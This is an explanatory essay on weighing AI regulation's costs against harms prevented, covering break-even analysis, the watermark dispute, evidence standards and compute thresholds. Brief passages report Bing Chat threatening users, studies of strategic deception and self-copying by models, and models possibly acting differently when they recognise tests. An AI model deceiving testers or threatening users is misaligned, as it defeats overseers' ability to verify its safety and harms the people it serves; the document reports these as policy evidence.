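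How much a US agency considers costs depends on the law that Congress wrote. In 2001, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, because Congress had told it to protect public health. But in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the court ruled that the agency should have considered costs before deciding that it was "appropriate" to regulate power plants' emissions of mercury and other pollutants. Whether an American AI regulator could or must consider costs would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the law that created it.

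### One measure, three answers

Suppose a model can give expert help with virology, and a regulator is considering two ways to keep it from people who want to start an epidemic. Under the first, the developer would offer this help only to laboratories that it had vetted. Under the second, anyone could use the model, but an automatic filter would block suspicious requests. The figures are invented:

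| | Yearly cost to the developer | Expected harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | $60 million | $20 million |
| Filter | $10 million | $14 million |

In the EU, the regulator could probably require vetting. Vetting is suitable, and it passes the necessity step because the filter prevents less harm. It costs three times as much as the harm it prevents, but a court might not find that clearly excessive when the danger is to public health and the estimates are so uncertain. The regulator could also lawfully choose the filter.

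Under the British rule, the developer would probably have to vet its customers. A ratio of three to one is well below the factor of ten for high risks to the public, and vetting leaves less risk than the filter. HSE compares each option with the present situation rather than with the next cheapest option, though an economist might object that the last $6 million of protection costs an extra $50 million. The rule comes from workplace safety, so applying it to an AI model is only a thought experiment.

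An American agency that followed the 1993 order would probably choose the filter, which has a net benefit of $4 million, over vetting, which has a net cost of $40 million. Vetting would look even worse once the agency included the cost to biologists who lost access, which HSE wouldn't count. The agency could still choose vetting if Congress had told it to put safety above cost, or if it could explain why the figures left out something important.

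These answers also depend on the estimate of harm, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If both options prevented ten times as much harm, vetting would have the larger net benefit, and all three systems would support it. If they prevented a tenth as much, vetting would cost 30 times its benefit and would probably fail under all three. The British rule would still require the filter, which would cost about seven times its benefit, while the American agency would have no economic case for either option.

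## How is the cost of a rule set against the harm it prevents?

A rule's benefit is the harm expected without it, multiplied by the share of that harm it would prevent. The rule is worth having if this benefit exceeds its total cost. For AI, nobody knows the benefit or the cost well, so analysts often ask how effective a rule would have to be for its benefit to equal its cost.

### The benefit is only the harm prevented

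A rule's benefit is only the part of the harm it would prevent, though people who argue for a rule tend to quote the whole harm. If AI-assisted fraud costs $10 billion a year and a rule would prevent 3% of it, the rule's benefit is $300 million a year.

benefit = expected harm without the rule × share that the rule prevents

Some protection would exist even without the rule. Some companies already filter dangerous biology requests, so a law requiring them to do so would add little safety or cost there. The benefit would come from companies that have no filters, and from stopping the others from dropping theirs when competition gets tougher.

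The share of harm a rule prevents is usually the least reliable number. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. UK AISI has described one approach, in which testers attack each safeguard separately, combine the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker, and use that estimate to model how far the delay deters real misuse.

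Suppose filters make an attack take a month of work instead of two days, and 40% of would-be attackers give up as a result. Testers can measure the added time, but the 40% is a guess about how long attackers would persist.

### What a rule costs

Staff and computing are the easiest costs to count. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company's bioweapons classifiers account for around 5% of the cost of running its models. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion a year running models would pay about $500 million for similar protection.

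Other proposals appear to have very low direct costs. *Position* (2025) argues that developers should have to release a small "analog" of each leading model for outsiders to study, and estimates the direct cost at $92,759, or about 0.1% of the large model's training budget. Direct cost may be the wrong measure, though, since a developer would probably worry more about what competitors could learn from the small model.

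The best-known cost estimates for the EU's AI Act date from 2021, when it was still a proposal, and they differ widely. The European Commission's impact assessment estimated that a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to check. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the Center had ignored how few systems would count as high-risk and had assumed that companies had no compliance measures to begin with.

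Neither estimate covers the duties on general-purpose models, because legislators added those later. The estimates therefore can't be used to judge the cost of the EU's code of practice for such models, and they don't apply to the American state laws either.

Several burdens never appear in a compliance budget:

- **Delay.** Users wait longer for a better model.
- **Benefits forgone.** Some users never get it, or get a version that refuses legitimate requests.
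- **Weaker competition.** If a rule keeps a rival out, customers pay more.
- **Intrusion.** Identity checks and automatic monitoring affect every user, including the great majority who would never misuse a model.
- **Displacement.** Some of the danger moves to models that the rule doesn't cover.

Lost benefits could be the largest of these costs, especially in medicine. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls the civilian benefits of combining AI with biotechnology promising, and looks for ways to reduce catastrophic risk without slowing legitimate biomedical work. But a regulator shouldn't count a product's whole value as lost. RAND (2026) argues that the value of AI depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. Users can also keep using an older model in the meantime, so the loss is only the difference in value between the old model and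 the new one.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis starts with a rule's cost and works out what would have to be true for the benefits to justify that cost. An October 2025 RAND report applies this logic to different ways of preventing and responding to AI risks.

The same method works for harms. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes how much AI would have to help criminals to add $1 billion or $10 billion to the damage from cybercrime. If that damage were $500 billion a year, for example, these would be increases of 0.2% and 2%. A regulator may find it easier to judge whether a 0.2% increase is plausible than to forecast the total damage.

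For epidemics, the starting point can be Righetti's estimate that models passing his two thresholds would add about $100 billion a year in expected deaths. Assume there is a 5% chance that the models covered by a rule reach those thresholds in a given year, and that the rule would cut the added risk by 20%. There are no data behind either percentage. The rule's yearly benefit is then:

$100 billion × 5% × 20% = $1 billion

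The reviewers of Righetti's report gave lower figures, and a rule might also be much less effective than hoped. The table keeps the 5% chance fixed and varies the other figures, with 1% as a second assumption about how much risk the rule prevents.

| Whose estimate | Added deaths per year | Value at $8.75 million per death | Benefit if the rule prevents 20% | Benefit if it prevents 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
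| Righetti | 12,000 | About $100 billion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| All 11 reviewers (median) | 6,000 | About $50 billion | $500 million | $25 million |
| The six specialists alone (median) | 2,000 | $17.5 billion | $175 million | $9 million |

Suppose the rule applies to ten companies, and each has to hire 25 specialists at $400,000 a year and run two trials a year like the novice laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million. That comes to about $14 million a year per company, or $140 million a year in all. The staffing figures are invented, but they are high for a rule that mainly requires testing and reporting.

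To break even, this rule would have to prevent 2.8% of the added risk on Righetti's estimate, 5.6% on the reviewers' and 16% on the specialists'. A regulator who thinks 20% is realistic can adopt the rule without deciding which estimate of the deaths is right. If 1% is more realistic, the rule costs more than it saves on all three estimates.

That makes the method sound more decisive than it is, because other choices can reverse the answer:

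- **The kind of average.** Righetti's figures are medians. If the averages are four times as high, the 1% rule would be worth $200 million on his estimate and would pay for itself.
- **Whose deaths count.** The estimate covers deaths worldwide, and the United States has about 4% of the world's people. If deaths fell in proportion to population and an American regulator counted only Americans, the $1 billion benefit would shrink to about $40 million.
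- **Existing safeguards.** Righetti assumes no added protection. If companies' own filters already stop half of the danger, the benefit of the rule halves too.
- **Other harms.** The same tests might also reduce cyberattacks, which would add to the benefit.

Righetti estimates the yearly harm at between $10 billion and $1 trillion. With the 5% and 20% assumptions, the benefit could then be between $100 million and $10 billion.

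Counting lives can also change the result. If a danger has a 5% chance of arising at all and would kill 12,000 people a year, a rule that prevents 20% of those deaths saves 120 people a year on average. But if the rule delays a treatment that would save 10,000 people a year, a delay of five days would lead to about 137 deaths, more than the rule prevents in a year. Most models won't produce such a treatment, and developers can do much of their testing without postponing a release, but delay can easily matter more than compliance staff salaries.

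A rule can pass a break-even test and still be a worse choice than another rule. Suppose a light rule costs $100 million and prevents 10% of the added risk, worth $500 million on Righetti's estimate. A heavy rule costs $550 million and prevents 12%, worth $600 million. Both pass, but the heavy rule costs $450 million more for only $100 million in extra benefit. Righetti similarly calls for "action, but not overreaction", and compares targeted safeguards, such as filters and restricted access, to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

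Supporters of several rules can count the same benefit more than once. If five rules would each prevent 30% of a harm on their own, together they would prevent about 83% of it, even if they work independently, and the fifth would add only about 7 percentage points. A regulator should measure the benefit of each new rule against the harm that remains under the existing ones.

### Risk that moves elsewhere

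A rule can work perfectly on every model it covers and still prevent much less harm than it seems to. Suppose restrictions block 30% of attackers, but a third of those switch to an equally good model from a developer the rule doesn't cover. The rule then stops only 20% of attackers. If nearly all of those blocked switch, the rule prevents almost no harm but still imposes its full burden.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models people who weigh the value of a dangerous capability against the cost of getting it. Once one developer shows that the capability is possible, better chips, more efficient algorithms and shared know-how make it cheaper for others to copy. More and more people then find it worth acquiring, which widens the gap between the number who want it and the number a government will tolerate. This suggests that an unchanged rule will prevent a smaller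 share of the harm each year.

So a restriction works partly by delaying harm. If criminals can download a comparable model six months later, a restriction worth $1 billion a year is worth about $500 million in total. It may still be worthwhile, particularly if defenders use those months to fix their software or stockpile vaccines. But a regulator who multiplied the first year's benefit by ten would overstate the benefit over a decade.

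A rule can make things worse if it pushes attackers from a hosted model to a downloaded one. A company that can see its users' conversations can notice an attack and close the account, but nobody monitors a downloaded model. However, a weaker model may make more mistakes, and some criminals won't bother to set one up. How many would switch has to be measured, and the number probably differs between organised ransomware groups and lone people with a grudge.

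### Who pays

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $2 million bill is 20% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 million a year, and 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. Legislators are aware of this, and California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Center for Data Innovation).

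Maldonado still worries about a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If compliance cost the same for every model, the total cost by 2030 would be about seven times the total by 2027, and most of the extra money might be spent on models that were no longer unusual.

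Critics also suspect that large companies like heavy rules because rivals can't afford them. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* makes this case against a proposal by Anthropic. The company already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and lobbyists, so a law requiring them turns an existing expense into a barrier for its competitors. The proposal's $1 billion spending test could also apply to a laboratory with no revenue yet.

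The direct costs don't support much of the argument, though the suspicion about motives may be fair. For a company that spends $1 billion, the invented $14 million bill above would be 1.4% of its spending. Needing permission that might take months, or never come, would be a much more serious obstacle.

Developers who let anyone download their models have a stronger complaint. They can't monitor users after a download, so a duty to do so would in effect forbid them to release a model in that form. This would also hurt their users. According to the same critique, capable open models give companies with small budgets useful tools at a fraction of the price, and those companies can run and control the models themselves. But developers' loss of control after release, which makes the rule so burdensome, also makes misuse harder to stop.

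Some of what people pay because of a rule is a transfer rather than a loss to society. If a rule drives out a cheap rival and customers pay an established company $10 million more for the same service, most of that money has moved from the customers to the company. Society loses the projects that customers give up because of the higher price and the improvements that the rival would have made. The customers may reasonably not care whether their money counts as a transfer or a loss.

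### The dispute over watermarks

In August 2026 Anthropic described how it watermarks text written by Claude. The AI Act requires developers to make AI-generated content detectable. A language model chooses each word from several likely candidates, and the watermark slightly favors some of them according to a secret key. A reader won't notice, but in a long passage someone with the key can see that the favored words appear more often than they would by chance. The method works poorly on short passages and on software code, where fewer words are interchangeable, and heavy editing can remove the mark.

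Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, argues that the burden of watermarking exceeds the harm it prevents. He thinks the threat of deepfakes, which legislators feared, has been largely overhyped. He has no sympathy for people who are angry because they can no longer cheat, but he objects that the watermark gives the many people hostile to any use of AI a tool for accusing others of it. It shows only whether someone used AI at all, so a writer who asked Claude to tidy a draft could look the same as one who had it write the whole thing.

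The main defence, given in the Act's preamble, is that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from authentic content, which creates risks of manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. In 2024, for example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. The Act also exempts tools that assist with standard editing, and it allows developers to take costs and technical limits into account.

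Masnick himself says the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content doesn't require marks on text that a model merely cleaned up, translated or spellchecked. Anthropic marks such text anyway, worldwide. Telling the different kinds of text apart would be complicated, and the company says it has no durable way to limit the mark to users covered by EU law. Masnick finds the second reason hard to believe, since websites block users by country all the time.

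If companies predictably do more than a law requires because drawing the line is difficult, the law caused the extra burden, and a regulator should count it in the rule's cost rather than blame it on Anthropic.

Masnick seems to have the stronger argument about text. A fraudster can use a downloadable model without a watermark or reword the output, so watermarking probably prevents only a small share of the harm, while honest users' text is still marked. The Arup case does little to support watermarking text, because a text watermark would not have stopped a fake video call. The case for marking video and images is stronger, because a convincing fake can do more damage and a label is less likely to embarrass an honest user. Nobody in the dispute has estimated the two numbers that would matter most, which are how much fraud the watermark prevents and how many people it will lead others to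 accuse unfairly.

### What the calculation can't settle

A rule that made companies search every user's private conversations for signs of crime might easily break even, because the calculation leaves out lost privacy unless someone gives it a monetary value. Analysts can ask people what they would pay to keep their conversations private. But a right is supposed to protect people even when violating it would produce a net benefit, so the size of that benefit can't decide the matter alone. Unlike a break-even test, the EU's legal test leaves room for this when it weighs burdens against benefits.

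A net benefit also doesn't show that a rule is fair. If a rule costs $140 million and prevents $1 billion of harm, the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still be $860 million better off, but they hardly ever do. A biologist who loses access to a useful model bears a real burden, yet gets only the same tiny reduction in risk as everyone else.

Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI developers have taken over life-or-death decisions, bypassing democratic processes. Their main concern is military AI, but the objection applies more widely. Whether a rule passes can depend on the figure of $8.75 million per death, the choice to count foreign deaths or the decision to use an average, though all three look like technical details.

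Irreversible harms raise a different problem, because a harm that is extreme enough can justify almost any expense. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones puts optimal American spending on reducing AI's existential risk at 1% of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year, and at more than 20% in some of his scenarios. At $8.75 million per death, $310 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of every American dying that year by about one in 10,000. No test can measure a change that small. Jones's estimate is a good argument for spending much more on safety overall, but it can't show that any particular rule would reduce the risk by that much.

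A government can repeal a bad rule, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded or bring back the victims of an epidemic. This is a reason to accept some rules whose benefits fall slightly short of their costs, if they keep a decision open until better evidence arrives. The same reasoning counts against rules that delay medicines, since the deaths of patients waiting for treatment are also irreversible.

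## How much evidence should be required before regulating?

The evidence a government needs depends on what it wants to do. A credible concern is enough to justify testing and incident reports, which cost little and are easy to drop. A ban needs much stronger evidence, unless the harm would be irreversible and waiting would remove the chance to prevent it.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

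In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. He said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argues for a similar standard in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. He points out that existing policies cover AI, as they do every other computer system, and thinks governments should depart from those policies only once they understand AI's marginal risk.

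Casado argues that the people raising alarms have a poor record. Many called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but companies have since released far more powerful models, and he says the effects on security threats have been minimal. People also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen a meaningful example.

However, Casado uses "marginal risk" more narrowly than usual, to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If AI tripled losses from fraud, the added risk would be large, but it wouldn't count as marginal risk in this sense because fraud is not a new class of risk.

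In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. They also criticize a milder 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues stress that companies hold much of the information regulators need and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they find, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

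Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes that history in more detail. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Cigarette manufacturers confirmed it in their own research but told the public that the science was uncertain. American regulators first required a warning on cigarette packets, a single mild line, in 1966.

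The tobacco case is a good argument for making companies disclose what they know, but a weaker one for acting before there is evidence, because the evidence on smoking already existed. A fair reading of history also has to include warnings that seem to have been wrong, such as those about GPT-2, alongside those that turned out to be right, as with tobacco.

Newsom requested the California report in the same month as his veto. It accepts that policy should follow evidence, but it counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm. Bommasani and colleagues note that one can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. Physicists can make this prediction because they have a well-tested theory of nuclear fission, but there is no comparable theory of what people will do with an AI model. The report recommends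 that governments speed up the supply of evidence through public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protections and reports of harm.

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by a chartered engineer who blogs as "prof serious", warns against rules for speculative harms. Such rules may restrict the experiments that would show whether the danger is real, so the uncertainty that justified them never ends. The engineer proposes an observatory with access to data on how people use a technology, including reports of incidents and near misses. It would report directly to bodies that could quickly order changes or restrict a use, and they could act on evidence from tests alone, before anyone was hurt. The proposal is much closer to Casper and colleagues' position than to Casado's, because companies would probably not hand over all that data unless the law required it.

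Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put less emphasis on restricting them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They also want serious institutional reform. They think slowing AI down can provide valuable time, but that some people have made preserving the status quo a goal in itself. One of their examples is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

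Precautionary writers would act on credible signs of irreversible harm. Uuk and colleagues lean toward this view on loss of control over AI. They argue that governments should respond to weak evidence of a possible catastrophe by seeking more evidence, rather than with dismissal or short-term alarm.

### Three kinds of harm

The table shows how each position applies to a harm that is frequent and visible, one that is rising, and one that has never happened. Some entries are inferences, because few of these writers discuss all three.

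| Position | Scams and fake intimate images | AI-assisted cyberattacks | An engineered epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casado | Use existing law | Wait until AI's contribution is clear | Make no new rules yet |
| Casper and colleagues | Require companies to report incidents | Require companies to report incidents | Require testing and documentation now |
| prof serious | Act on the observed harm | Act on tests, near misses and incidents | Act on tests, but not on conjecture |
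| Kapoor and colleagues | Help institutions adapt | Make software harder to attack | Prepare for outbreaks |
| Precautionary view | Act on the observed harm | Restrict the most dangerous abilities early | Act on credible signs |

Scams and fake intimate images made with AI are already hurting people. Bengio and colleagues describe these harms as well documented but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited. A government that insisted on understanding AI's marginal risk could therefore still refuse to act, which seems unreasonable when there are so many known victims. But Casado's point about existing law is strongest here, because fraud is a crime whatever tool the criminal uses, so police and banks can respond without waiting for an AI law.

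Cyberattacks are a harder case for Casado. AI-assisted attacks have risen, but nobody has estimated how much of the damage AI has added, so the evidence arguably still doesn't meet his condition for new rules. Waiting is dangerous when a harm is growing. If attacks doubled every six months and a law took 18 months to pass and take effect, attacks would be eight times as common by then.

The observatory would do better in this case. It could have responded to the first completed attack on a simulated company network, in April 2026, by demanding incident reports and telling companies to fix their software, then added restrictions as attacks appeared. More secure software also protects against attackers who don't use AI, so the case for it hardly depends on measuring AI's contribution.

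An engineered epidemic is the hardest case because close monitoring and a quick response can fail if the first clear sign is the catastrophe itself. The warning would have to come from tests and near misses. For loss of control, the evidence from tests is mixed. Uuk and colleagues found seven assessments of strategic deception, which they judged weakly plausible, but only two studies of whether models can copy themselves to other machines, and the results of those two conflict.

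They argue that regulators should not demand the same standard of evidence for every type of risk, because dangers with complicated causes tend to look less well supported than simple ones, even when they are just as serious. This is reasonable up to a point, but if weaker evidence were always enough for a worse harm, people could win any argument by imagining something worse. Regulators should at least ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen and some test results that support part of it.

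Building resilience avoids some of this problem. Disease surveillance and vaccine factories would help against natural outbreaks too, so a government doesn't have to settle how much danger AI adds before paying for them. But they take years to build, and it is much less clear what would help people recover from losing control of an AI system.

### Why a quiet past says little about rare disasters

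People often treat the absence of disasters as evidence that a technology is safe. For rare disasters, it is very weak evidence. Suppose the chance of a disaster is the same every year and none has happened in 20 years. If the yearly chance is p, the probability of 20 quiet years in a row is (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>. This falls to 5% when p is about 14%:

highest compatible yearly chance = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 13.9%

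At 95% confidence, 20 quiet years therefore rule out only yearly chances above about 14%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For larger samples, the "rule of three" approximates this limit as three divided by the number of observations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff use the rule to set an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in trials. By this rule, ruling out a yearly chance above 1% would take about 300 quiet years.

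The 14% is an upper limit, not an estimate. The 20 years are also compatible with a chance of zero, so they can't show that a disaster is likely. But they don't help much in choosing between the numbers that people argue about. In the worked example from Righetti's report, the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic was about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with a much more capable model. The chance of 20 years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower figure and 80% at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should still give the higher one a 45% chance after those 20 years.

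The record for AI is also much shorter than 20 years, because years without an attack when models were weak reveal little about the risk from strong ones. If models that could seriously help with such an attack had existed for two years, the formula would rule out only yearly chances above 78%. Nobody thinks the chance is anywhere near that high, but that belief is based on other evidence, such as the difficulty of the laboratory work and how few people want to start an epidemic.

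The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch, so the record should never have outweighed a specific warning.

The absence of damage is much better evidence about frequent harms than about rare ones. If people had used a model three million times without causing serious harm, the rate of serious harm would probably be below one in a million uses. Casado's argument about GPT-2 therefore gives fairly strong reason to doubt that such models routinely cause disasters, but little reason to doubt that a much more capable model might cause one.

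Both calculations assume that someone would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who see no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, and for how long. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a city's residents report that they were not burgled, burglary is probably rare there, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much less reassuring. An epidemic would be hard to miss, but hacking can more easily go unnoticed. For example, victims of the accidental intrusions of 2026 learned about them from Anthropic.

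### When is it worth waiting for more information?

Waiting is valuable if better evidence could change the decision, but people may be harmed in the meantime. Suppose a new model has a 40% chance of causing $1.5 billion of harm a year for five years. A rule costing $400 million a year would prevent all of it. A trial will show within a year whether the danger is real.

| Choice | Expected net benefit over five years |
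|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now, and repeal it after a year if there is no danger | $1.96 billion |
| Wait a year, then adopt the rule if the danger is real | $1.76 billion |
| Adopt the rule now, with no way to repeal it | $1 billion |
| Wait a year, but find that people have downloaded the model and the rule can no longer prevent anything | $0 |

The best choice is to adopt the rule and be ready to drop it. This beats waiting by $200 million, the rule's expected net benefit in the first year. That advantage would disappear if the chance of danger were below about 27%, because the rule's expected first-year cost would then exceed its expected savings.

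If the government could never repeal the rule, waiting would be better by $760 million, even though the permanent rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. This situation gives the strongest support to the caution that Casado and the engineer recommend. But if people could download the model during the year, even the permanent rule would be much better than waiting. The precautionary argument is strongest in this second situation, because it depends on losing the chance to act as well as on the size of the harm.

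The example makes waiting look better than it often is, because it assumes the trial will be conclusive. The novice laboratory trial took more than a year of staff time and still could not rule out a doubling of novices' success. Waiting is also useless if nobody collects evidence in the meantime. A government that delays a rule should therefore say what it expects to learn, who will find it out, and by when.

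### Why reporting needs less evidence than a ban

Break-even analysis can also show how likely a danger has to be before a measure is worth its cost. Suppose a danger, if real, would cause $10 billion of harm a year. Testing and reporting would cost $50 million a year and prevent 5% of that harm, or $500 million, so they are worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 10% ($50 million ÷ $500 million). A ban would cost $7 billion a year in lost benefits and prevent 90% of the harm, or $9 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 78% ($7 billion ÷ $9 billion).

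A low-cost rule can still cost more than the harm it prevents. If testing and reporting prevented only 0.3% of the harm, or $30 million, they would cost more than that even if the danger were certain. The information they produced might still justify them, because a regulator who learned that the danger was real could then take stronger action.

Casper and colleagues draw a related distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including government registration of advanced models, outside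 assessments, and reports on security, shutdown procedures and serious incidents.

Critics say that so many duties would be a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. That is a fair answer for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but a small developer may have made no such promise and has less money to pay outside assessors. Some process rules also affect people other than the developer. Labels on AI-generated content, for example, can burden millions of honest users, as the dispute over Claude's watermark shows. Regulators should judge each measure separately, since the case for incident reports doesn't automatically extend to the other 14.

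When the evidence fits several possibilities, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under each. Incident reporting would make sense whether AI had added a little or a lot to cybercrime, but a ban on models that can write attack code would make sense only if AI had added a lot, because defenders use the same models to find flaws. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends that institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they don't know, and revise their controls as they learn, rather than wait for definitive proof or impose broad restrictions based on speculation.

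### Who should have to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can release a model if the government has to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

It is reasonable to put some of the burden of proof on developers, because they know the most about their models and profit from releasing them. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a 2026 paper that compares AI governance with aviation, proposes that the deployer, rather than the certifier, show that claims about a system remain valid. It also recommends that governance documents specify from the start what evidence would demonstrate compliance.

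But nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous properties, so a law that literally required proof of safety would amount to a ban. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that governments increasingly ask for evidence that tests can't supply, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Even 3,000 tests without a failure would only show that the model probably fails less than 0.1% of the time in tests like those, and a model that recognised the tests might behave differently elsewhere.

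A law could instead require developers to show that failures are rarer than some acceptable rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set such a rate for high-risk AI. It calls for public deliberation to choose one, similar to the process that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. Choosing a rate will be harder for AI than it was for aviation, because many uses of AI have no accident record to start from.

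A sensible compromise is to require developers to run specified tests and hand over the results, and to require the government to explain why those results justify a severe restriction. If a developer refuses to run a test, the regulator can reasonably assume that the result would have been bad. Where possible, the regulator should set the standard for judging results before the tests begin. Otherwise it can demand more evidence whenever it dislikes a result, and a developer can dispute the standard after failing to meet it.

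### Temporary rules tend to stay

The main objection to regulating early and revising later is that governments often don't revise. Britain reintroduced income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure and still has it. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may want it kept so that new rivals have to pay too, and the officials who enforce it may come to see it as essential.

A rule's effects can last after a government repeals it. The engineer who proposed the observatory warns that changing a regulation may be much easier than undoing its technical consequences. Suppose a government banned downloadable models for three years. Customers would build their products around models that run on a few large companies' servers, and the developers of downloadable models would close or move abroad. Letting the ban expire would not bring those developers back.

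This is a serious objection to bans and to rules about how developers must build their models. It is weaker against reporting duties, since a company that no longer has to file reports can stop. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that information from reports could still lead to heavier regulation, but reply that this would happen only because the information had persuaded policymakers. That seems too optimistic, because an agency set up to collect reports may look for more to do regardless of what they contain. But this risk is small compared with that of leaving governments ignorant.

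Doing nothing can also have lasting effects. The early internet's designers wrote its protocols for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by 1976, and in 1988 a student's program spread to 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments missed the chance to build in better security before the weaknesses became too widespread to remove. They may be right, though a strict security rule in 1976 could have prevented the openness that made the internet so useful. A requirement to report break-ins would have carried much less risk and shown earlier how quickly the problem was growing.

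## How well do present laws and bills match burden to severity?

Present laws match burden to severity only loosely. They mostly use computing power and revenue to decide which developers to cover, so the developers of a harmless model and a dangerous one can have the same duties. The EU's rules come closest to making the burden rise with test results. The main federal bills in the United States would let the government block a model, but they differ in how much the government would have to prove first.

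### Computing power and company size

Three American states have laws on advanced models, and all three use nearly the same trigger. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its strictest rules apply only to those with $500 million or more in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act at first also covered "distilled" models, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced this with California's language, and that Illinois's SB 315 matches it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

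For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

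Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for either threshold. The American one comes from a 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Training has also become more efficient, so a newer model can match an older one with far less computing power. And many recent models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

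Both triggers are still rough guides to expected harm. More computing power usually means a more capable model, and so a higher chance that an attempted attack succeeds. More revenue usually means more users, and so more attempts. But neither accounts for whether people can download the model. A company that gives its model away may earn too little to fall under the strictest American rules, even if criminals prefer its model. The attackers that Britain's cyber agency observed in autumn 2026 often used cheap downloadable models.

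### What the EU requires

Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, look for and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The trigger for these duties is more flexible than the American one. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is much less capable than the leading ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, taking account of its abilities and number of users, and can change the threshold itself.

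The EU's code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, the code requires more extensive evaluations depending on the results of "lighter-touch" ones. This is the clearest case in current law of a burden that rises with demonstrated risk.

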